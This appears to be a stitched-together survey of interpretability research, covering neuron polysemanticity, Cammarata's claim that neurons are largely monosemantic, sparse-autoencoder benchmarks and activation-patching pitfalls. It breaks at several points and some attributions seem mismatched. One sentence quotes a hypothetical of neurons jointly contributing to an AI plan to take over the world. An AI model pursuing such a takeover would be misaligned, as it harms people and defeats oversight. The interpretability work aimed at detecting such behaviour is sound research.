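A neuron in the next layer that reads h with weights v receives an input that is off by v · (a − b)(f₁ − f₂)/2. If v · a = v · b for everything that reads the layer, the error doesn't reach the rest of the network, and the network's behavior doesn't depend on the difference between the two features. If some neuron has v · a = 1 and v · b = 0, its input should be 1 when only the first feature is on and 0 when only the second is, but the merged version gives 0.5 in both cases.

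When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encodes the character count with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction about whether to start a new line. Removing that part had a large effect only where a new line came next. The network therefore uses differences in position along the curve. But this doesn't show whether the curve or the ten latents are the correct features, since both can describe the same change.

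Results from SAEs trained to account for later computation suggest the same conclusion. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains some SAEs to preserve the model's final output instead of the layer's activations, and reports that training is robust to a change of seed. According to Shi and colleagues, however, the SAEs trained only on the output learned different features from different seeds. Requiring the SAEs to also match the activations of later layers made the features stable. Evidently, many dictionaries preserve the output equally well, but fewer also preserve how the network computes it.

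To support the reply, researchers would need to show that changing one proposed feature while holding the other fixed has its own predictable effect on later layers, and that ignoring supposedly irrelevant distinctions does no harm, even on rare inputs. Different methods and seeds would also have to produce the same distinctions. A result from Makelov and colleagues could serve as a test case. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", and GPT-2 Small represents which name came first. They found this yes-or-no property spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of sentences. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether these latents play different roles. If all ten have the same effect on later layers, the SAE has split one feature into ten, but if their effects differ, the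 network uses distinctions that the researchers' description leaves out.

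## Whether mixed neurons reflect the network or the tools

Dictionary methods became popular largely because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, presented this neuron as a mixture of unrelated things because it responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that such neurons were an obstacle to the group's attempt to explain InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Superposition became the leading explanation for them.

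In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew that explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he wrote at the AI startup Goodfire. He now thinks that most neurons have one job that people can understand, and that researchers, himself included, missed this because of weak tools and flaws in the early networks they studied. He calls this a working hypothesis.

### The V shape

Cammarata looked again at the images that activate the neuron for something they might all show, and settled on a V shape. A cat's face comes to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires on fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability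 Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

On either reading, nobody can tell a cat from a car by looking at this neuron alone, but the reason differs. If the neuron mixes two features through superposition, the network must use other neurons to distinguish them. If it detects V shapes, it carries one feature, and the mistake was describing it by the objects in the pictures.

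*Zoom In* also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind. This is a better argument than the one based on the V shape, because it concerns what the network does with the neurons rather than what a person sees in the images. It removes a piece of evidence for superposition in one network, but doesn't show that superposition is absent.

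Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has a neuron for each kind. They were not full of the unrelated mixtures we would expect if a shortage of neurons caused mixing. These results would be strong evidence if other people, working without his hypothesis in mind, judged the neurons the same way.

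### Related offshoots

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

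The history explains why the two jobs share a neuron, but it doesn't separate them. A researcher who used this neuron to detect "iy" would still get false alarms on "do it yourself". Cammarata claims that the mixture isn't arbitrary, which makes it easier to understand and predict.

### What the audits counted

The neurons in the language-model audits belong to the MLP, a part of every layer in these models. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed output vector to the model's running activation vector. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a smooth variant of the ReLU, so the activation can be clearly positive or clearly negative. A negative activation subtracts the output vector instead of adding it, so Cammarata treats each sign as a separate *pole* of the neuron.

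| Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | 1.7% interpretable by the most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 randomly chosen neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles | About 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. A neuron with one job at each pole adds two successes to the count of poles, although it has two jobs. The standard for success also changed. In 2023 Cammarata's group at OpenAI had a language model write an explanation of each neuron, then scored the explanation by how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from it. The new standard of "one main job" allows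 small related offshoots. An explanation could easily miss these, which would lower its score under the 2023 method.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports both GPT-2 XL figures, which at least concern the same 307,200 neurons. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the rise to 70%. A looser standard could explain some of the rise, and better tools could explain the rest.

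Cammarata says that the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he counts only strong activations, he puts the share closer to 97%, though his samples are fairly small.

### What a neuron does

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. It studies another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a *mixture of experts*. Its MLPs consist of many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The researchers group a neuron's activations by the other neurons that cause them and those that use them, and call each group a mode. Most neurons had only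 one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so the strongest activations accounted for most of the neurons' effect on its predictions. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only that description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Where a neuron was strongly active, the only case measured, activations simulated from its description undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing it.

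The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a description can reach that score while leaving out one of the neuron's functions. If half the passages in such a test activate the neuron, and a tenth of those do so because of a second, unrelated function that the description omits, a model that judged everything else correctly would miss only 5% of all the passages. The paper's appendix includes a neuron of roughly this type, which responds to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes.

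In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

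A neuron can therefore have a clear effect and still be a poor detector. A search for password cracking that used the "John" neuron would also return text about Bible study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

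### Objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The worry about looseness is reasonable, because a determined person can find something in common between almost any two things. One could check this by mixing the top examples of two randomly chosen neurons and asking the same raters to find one main job. If they often succeeded, the 90% would mean little.

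Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account, even if researchers understand part of what each neuron does. In the Hindustan Times article, he suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The experiments don't rule this out, because the 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, and activations that hardly matter there could still matter on rare inputs.

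testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related problem. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so much depends on which texts researchers study. The post also points out that outsiders can't check whether the methods work on companies' closed models.

In an outside test of the sparsity result, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, explaining a single prediction would take more neurons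 as models grow.

Tigges and colleagues also left out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective partly because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used. These measurements also don't test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

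### Neurons and dictionary directions in front of human judges

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find neurons or dictionary directions easier to understand. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 met the requirements and finished. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine contrasting images, and had to pick which of two new images matched the first group. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

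The researchers began with 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. This method writes activations as sums of directions, using no negative numbers. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

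In the first experiment, participants could sometimes succeed without seeing the pattern. For example, if a neuron responded to fish scales and the contrasting images showed dogs, they could simply pick the fish. The other two experiments drew the contrasting images from the same or similar categories as the activating ones, which Colin and colleagues say only partly solved the problem.

| Network | Contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
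|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If participants guessed whenever they didn't see the pattern, the second row means that they saw it on about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with directions. The neurons often had a recognizable pattern, but the directions were clearly easier to recognize. The directions also influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

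This result doesn't settle what the networks' own units are. Each direction came from a neuron's top images, so it could pick out the largest group among them. For the InceptionV1 neuron, the same procedure might return a direction for cat faces. Most people would recognize cat faces faster than a V shape, even if the neuron detects V shapes. The experiment also didn't cover Cammarata's claims about language models or his retrained InceptionV1.

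Colin and colleagues found that directions in ResNet50 were spread over more neurons than those in VGG16, and interpreted this as more superposition, but rotated axes would produce the same spread. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) notes that in an earlier automated version of the test, differences between networks came mainly from a small number of very uninterpretable neurons, so an average can hide how much interpretability varies among a network's neurons.

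### Telling the causes apart

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) acknowledges that superposition is only one possible cause of a mixed neuron. Another is that the axes are rotated, as in the earlier example with two perpendicular features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses rotation to explain some odd neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on those neurons. Rotation is also a less natural explanation where a ReLU follows, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the features beforehand changes what the network computes. Clock faces and combination locks are both dials, so at least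 part of the third mixture may come from how the neuron was described.

A mixed neuron can also arise by chance, which is called *incidental polysemanticity*. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that random starting weights can produce mixed neurons even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose each feature ends up on the neuron that was most sensitive to it before training. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs of features. If the network has 1,000 neurons, each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one even though about 900 neurons have no feature.

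Poor descriptions can make a neuron look mixed when it isn't. Cammarata found one that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. Once he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words too. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that common measures of superposition can also make a neuron look mixed when it responds to one word with several meanings, such as "bank".

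The way researchers count can also exaggerate mixing. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the most active neurons for positive film reviews were also among the most active for negative ones. About 30% would overlap by chance, and a neuron that only detects writing about films could be counted as polysemantic because it would be active for both classes.

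Three experiments would help separate these causes: retraining the network from new starting weights, giving it more neurons than features, and testing the neuron on inputs that have only the trait supposedly shared by everything that activates it.

| Cause | New starting weights | More neurons than features | Inputs with only the shared trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Pairs may change | Mixing mostly disappears | Little response |
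| Rotated axes | Different mixtures | Mixing can remain | Little response |
| Chance | Different pairs | A few mixed neurons remain | Little response |
| Related offshoots | Similar combinations return | Neurons become narrower | Response to cases in between |
| Poor description | The same trait returns | Little change | Strong response |

Checkpoints saved during training give more direct evidence of whether a neuron's two features grew out of one, because they show whether the neuron responded to one feature before it responded to two. To test whether the features are instead rotated relative to the neurons, researchers can look for a single rotation of the layer's axes that gives every axis one meaning.

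The cat-and-car neuron already passes part of the last test, since it fires on pool tables and bullet trains but not on a dobermann's face, which is less pointed. But Cammarata arrived at the V shape by looking at images that activate the neuron, so a fair test would use new images chosen in advance, including cat faces and other objects with equally sharp V shapes. If the cats consistently produced a stronger response, the neuron would be detecting something about cats as well as the V.

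## Tests of whether a tool has separated two features

A latent that merges two features can still have a sensible description and help to reconstruct the activations, so finding a merge requires a test designed to detect it. Researchers can plant features whose directions they know, compare a trained tool with a partly random one, or change the activations and see how the model responds.

### Planted features

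Suppose a researcher wants to know how close two features can be before an SAE merges them. The researcher picks a unit vector w₁ for the first feature and a perpendicular unit vector u, and gives the second feature the direction

w₂ = cos θ · w₁ + sin θ · u,

which lies at an angle θ to the first. To make the features occur together more often than chance, the researcher draws two correlated normal random numbers for each input and switches on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold. If each feature is on for 10% of inputs, a correlation of 0.5 between the numbers puts both on together for 3.2% of inputs instead of 1%. Training SAEs on such data at many angles and correlations shows where they start to merge the pair.

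The usual score is the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest dictionary direction. For a pair that is close together, this score can hide the merge it should reveal, because a latent halfway between two features has a cosine of cos(θ/2) with both:

| Angle between the features | Cosine of the halfway latent with each |
|---|---|
| 90° | 0.71 |
| 60° | 0.87 |
| 50° | 0.91 |
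| 30° | 0.97 |

Under Bal's cosine similarity threshold of 0.90, a single latent halfway between two features counts as recovering both whenever they are less than about 52 degrees apart. Matching latents to features one to one prevents this, since each latent then counts for only one feature.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses one-to-one matching in a much larger test. Its synthetic layer has 768 dimensions and 16,384 features. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its general one. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. *SynthSAEBench* also computes an F1 score for each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature.

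The best SAE had an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear readout could detect those features better than the SAE did. Stronger correlations between features let the SAEs explain more of the variance but slightly lowered their F1, as one would expect if the SAEs were mixing correlated features.

Matching pursuit SAEs pick their latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso narrowed the layer so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features' directions less well. Anyone judging them by reconstruction would have concluded that they had improved.

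Cosine similarity tests only an SAE's dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues test the encoder separately by checking whether the active latents correspond to the features that are present. An SAE can do well on one test and badly on the other.

Failing a planted test is more informative than passing one. Synthetic data of this kind satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so an SAE that merges features there is unlikely to do better in a language model. Passing shows only that the SAE can separate the planted pair at the angle and frequencies the researcher chose, and nobody knows how strongly a language model's features are correlated or how much they overlap.

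### Checking the metrics

For language models, researchers have to judge SAEs by indirect metrics, many of them from SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin checked some of these metrics on planted features. He trained 35 SAEs of five types on data from *SynthSAEBench* and compared each SAE's scores with how well its dictionary matched the true directions.

One metric trains a classifier on the latents most useful for detecting a feature. With 16 latents, the classifiers detected single features with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE. Yet the SAEs' average matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, and 0.56 corresponds to an angle of 56 degrees.

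A classifier that reads several latents can detect a feature accurately by undoing a merge. If one latent has the value f₁ + f₂ and another has the value f₂, subtracting the second from the first gives f₁ exactly. High accuracy therefore shows that the code contains the information, but not that any latent represents the feature alone. Limiting the classifier to one latent makes the test stricter. For single features, SAE rankings by accuracy and by matched cosine had a correlation of 0.70 when the classifier used one latent and 0.49 when it used 16. For combinations of features, such as "f₁ or f₂", the correlation was 0.48 with one latent and 0.87 with 16.

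Another metric, *spurious correlation removal*, seems to test for merging more directly. Researchers train a classifier on examples in which two concepts always occur together, for instance texts in which all the doctors are men. They then zero the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measure how much of the classifier's bias disappears. If the SAE separates the concepts, researchers should be able to remove one and keep the other.

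Chanin included in this test a perfect SAE, which had the exact directions and values of the 4,096 most common features. When he removed ten latents, the perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When he removed 500, SAEs with better dictionaries tended to score worse (the correlation between dictionary quality and score was −0.64). A perfect dictionary may need only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so removing a fixed number would also delete latents for other concepts. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using this metric.

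Even the better metrics often fail to detect small differences. Chanin trained four similar versions of one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics could reliably tell the versions apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best with each seed. A change in training that separated a few more features could easily go unnoticed.

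### Random controls

A different check is to ask how well a tool would score if it had learned much less. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B alongside three kinds of control. In the first, the dictionary directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In the second, they could move, but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random while the dictionary learned. The main comparisons came out as follows:

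| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random control |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Automated interpretability measures how well a written description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a single latent. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the tool has separated country from language, the model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

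Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The conclusion is reasonable, but the controls were less random than the table suggests. For reconstruction, interpretability and editing, the close scores came from the control whose directions could change during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a layer this wide typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A latent in this control could therefore start almost unrelated to a feature and learn a substantial part of its direction.

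The control with a fully fixed dictionary did much worse on editing and reconstruction. It scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing, and in one type of SAE it explained only 58% of the variance. But on sparse probing it matched the trained SAE at one sparsity level, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept by chance. Probing scores therefore depend little on what the dictionary has learned, and less than reconstruction and editing scores do.

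If a trained SAE scores about the same as a random control, that doesn't show that the SAE merges features, because the test may not measure separation. For example, a latent that merges Christmas and December could get a perfect interpretability score with the description "Christmas or December".

Makelov and colleagues reached a different result in 2024 when they tested SAEs on the sentences about Mary and John. Researchers had already studied closely how GPT-2 Small performs this task. Makelov and colleagues used labels to find a direction for each property that mattered, such as which name came first. The SAEs also contained interpretable latents for the task, but the labelled directions gave better control over the model's answer. This result doesn't directly contradict Korznikov and colleagues, because it compares SAEs with labelled directions rather than random ones. It suggests that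 a task with a known answer can expose shortcomings that general benchmarks miss.

### Swapping activations

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale, from the claim that a feature is present in a layer to the claim that it explains what the network computes. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of the scale. Stronger claims need an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

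The most common intervention is *activation patching*. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some of the activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the first run's output changes to match the second run's. They can copy a whole layer, the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), a single neuron, or a *subspace* (the part of the activation vector along one or a few chosen directions).

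A swap moves every feature that affects the copied part and differs between the two inputs. If one text is about Christmas in December and the other is about neither, replacing the whole layer's activations changes both features. The output may then change as predicted even if the layer has merged them. Patching a single attention head has the same problem, because its output vector can also carry many features.

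Swapping a single neuron, which is a smaller unit than a head, can still change several features. In the earlier example of a layer with axes rotated by 45 degrees, the features had the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Suppose the first input has neither feature and the second has only feature 1, so the activation vectors are (0, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Copying the first neuron's value from the second input into the first gives (0.71, 0), which corresponds to f₁ = 0.5 and f₂ = −0.5. The swap changes feature 2, even though its value was zero in both inputs.

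Patching along a feature's direction avoids this problem only when the directions are perpendicular. In the earlier example, "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.71, 0.71), so an input with only "happy" has the activation vector (0.71, 0.71). If a researcher replaces its component along the "cat" direction with that of an input that has neither feature, the result is (0, 0.71). This corresponds to "happy" at 1 and "cat" at −0.71, although neither input had the "cat" feature.

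The solution is to work out the amounts of both features together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to exchange two concepts. If V is the matrix whose columns are the two directions, the amounts are

c = V⁺h,

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the combination of the two directions closest to h. The researchers swap the two entries of c to get c′ and set

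h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

For the input with only "happy", c is (0, 1), so the swap gives (1, 0) and the new activation vector is exactly the one for "cat". The part of the activation vector perpendicular to both directions stays the same. But the correction covers only these two features, so the swap can still disturb a third feature that overlaps with them.

To test whether a tool has separated two features, a researcher needs inputs that differ in both features and a swap that should change only one. Swapping the first feature should change behaviour that depends on it without changing behaviour that depends on the second. The same must hold in reverse when the researcher swaps the second feature.

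### A swap that works for the wrong reason

In 2023, Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that patching a subspace can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace for the feature. A layer with three neurons is enough to show how. Suppose the first and third neurons both have the value of a feature f, and the second is always 0. The output is

2h₂ + h₃,

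so the network ignores the first neuron and gets f from the third.

Suppose one input has f = 0 and activation vector (0, 0, 0), and another has f = 1 and activation vector (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches the first with the second along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. The new activation vector is (½, ½, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 1, just as it would if the feature had changed. But the third neuron, which the network actually uses, is still 0. The patch moved half of the difference in the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, into the second neuron, which does affect it but is normally inactive.

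Removing this direction would be just as misleading. On the input with f = 1, removal changes the activation vector to (½, −½, 1) and the output from 1 to 0. Patching the parts of the direction separately does reveal the problem. Copying only the first or only the second neuron has no effect, because the network ignores the first and the second is 0 in both runs. Copying only the third changes the output from 0 to 1. The nonzero second neuron in the patched activation vector is another warning sign, because that neuron is 0 on every real input.

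Makelov, Lange and Nanda found such cases in GPT-2 Small's completion of the Mary and John sentences and in factual recall. They also described a case where subspace patching worked properly. The risk is greatest when a method searches for the direction that changes the output most, because the search can return a combination like (1, 1, 0).

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied that some sensible explanations also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how the directions had been trained and evaluated. Their objection doesn't refute the three-neuron example, but that example doesn't show how common the problem is. Both sides allow subspace patching, provided that researchers have more evidence than a successful swap.

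### Latents that match but never activate

Bal used a toy model to show that an SAE can have a dictionary direction that closely matches a feature and still fail to detect that feature. For each of the model's 22 features, he found the latent with the closest direction, presented the feature on its own, and checked whether the latent was active. He also set the latent to zero to see whether the feature disappeared from the model's output. He calls a latent *causally inert* if it is never active when its feature is present, since setting it to zero then changes nothing.

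The two inert matches in the well-trained SAE had cosines above 0.999. In a degraded SAE that used 13 latents per input, the closest latents for 17 features were inert. In the abstract, Bal describes all 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold, but most were only the closest matches available. Bal identifies only one above the threshold in the text, at 0.92. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible setup, 18 latents in the degraded SAE passed the threshold, and three of them were inert. The well-trained SAE again had two inert matches.

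In both near-perfect matches, the latent was active only for another feature stored in the opposite direction. Bal could still change the silent feature by forcing the latent's value below zero, which the encoder never does. In one pair, this raised the silent feature's output by 310 times the average change in the other features. A latent can therefore be very effective for steering a feature even when it is useless for monitoring it, so each use needs its own test.

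Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents was inert. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal suggests that the dictionary has too few separate directions for these subjects. This is weak evidence of a merge, because some of the cosines were as low as 0.30, and directions estimated from so few prompts may share something unrelated to the concepts. A better test would check whether the latent is active for all eight subjects and whether removing it affects the model's answers about each.

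### A small component with a large effect

The size of a component doesn't show how much the network depends on it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change in a layer's activations affects the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text. Averaging the results over 1,000 texts gave one direction per token. The *J-space* is the set of activation vectors that can be written as a weighted sum of a few of these directions, with no negative weights.

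The researchers then measured vectors for concepts such as particular sports or countries. To get each vector, they recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, built from 16 token directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

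To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the concept it had chosen for another from the same category. Swapping the J-space parts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5%. The smaller effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant token directions at their normal values, so it probably came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

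If the part of a concept vector outside the J-space holds 93–94% of the variance, its cosine with the full vector is about 0.97. A dictionary direction that matched this part would pass a threshold of 0.90 but have almost no influence on the model's reports. If two concepts differed mainly in their J-space parts, a tool could merge them with little increase in reconstruction error.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the J-space part's natural influence, because the researchers gave every swap the same magnitude, although the J-space part is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. They also chose its directions for their effect on the model's words, so an advantage in verbal reports is not surprising, though the size of the advantage is informative.

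The remainder may still matter for other behaviour. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the J-space reading only when the model was asked when the events took place. The model must have used the tense in both cases. A tool that read only the J-space would have missed it when the model was continuing the passage, so a researcher has to choose an intervention that tests the behaviour of interest.

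### Checking a suspected merge

Suppose that one latent or probe seems to respond to two features, A and B. These steps can help to find out whether it merges them and why:

1. Collect inputs with only A, only B, both and neither, at several strengths and in varied contexts. If A and B never occur apart, the remaining steps can't separate them.
2. Compare the tool's output on the four groups. If inputs with only A and only B produce the same range of values, the tool doesn't distinguish them, even if its description mentions only one. If it is silent on one group, look for another latent that covers the missing cases, as happens in absorption.
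3. Train a probe on the same activations to tell inputs with only A from inputs with only B. Test it on new topics, and check its selectivity to make sure that it hasn't just memorized examples. If it works, the layer distinguishes the features and the tool has lost the difference. If it fails, try a nonlinear probe and other tokens before concluding that the layer has merged them.
4. If the probe works, add two artificial features to real activations, with roughly the same overlap, strengths and frequencies as A and B. Retrain the tool from several random seeds. If it usually merges the artificial pair as well, the training method is probably the cause.
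5. Take inputs that differ in both features and swap only A, then only B. Each swap should change the behaviour that depends on its own feature and leave the other alone. Compare the results with swaps of the same size along random directions, and check that the patched activations resemble real ones.

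## What gets past each limit, and at what cost

A researcher who has confirmed a merge and has some idea of its cause can usually try a remedy. If a probe's labels caused the merge, better examples or a different token may be enough. The other remedies are for tools that have to find the features themselves, and most require far more resources.

### Solving for each input

An SAE can have good directions and still estimate their latent values poorly, because its encoder handles every input in one pass. Experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues with the true dictionary showed that replacing the encoder with a solver such as FISTA removes that limit. The gain is small with the dictionaries researchers have in practice. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a greedy solver to recompute the latent values of public SAEs for layer 20 of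 Google's Gemma 2 9B. The solver could use no more latents on each input than the SAE had used, and it reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5%.

A solver also needs many rounds of calculation for every activation vector. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed a compromise called LISTA, which turns the rounds of ISTA into the layers of a trained encoder. This is faster, but the encoder learns from a particular dataset, so it may again fail on unfamiliar combinations.

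A solver can also be too powerful, according to an argument that Shi and colleagues attribute to Senthooran Rajamanoharan and others. A network's next layer starts with weighted sums and a simple nonlinearity, so the network may be unable to use a feature that only an iterative solver can extract. Rajamanoharan and the others did not test this. A network with many layers could perhaps carry out several iterations, one per layer, so the argument doesn't rule such features out.

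### Larger dictionaries

An SAE with too few latents has to leave features out or mix them, and the obvious remedy is to add more. Engels and colleagues measured what this achieves on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 60 active latents per token. According to Shi and colleagues, the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary of size D fits the curve

0.186 + 2.708 · D^(−0.317).

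The curve gives these values:

| Latents (D) | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 |
| 16 million | 0.20 |
| 850 million | 0.19 |

Halving the part that depends on D takes about nine times as many latents. The other part, 0.186, never shrinks, so it looks like a limit on what any dictionary can explain.

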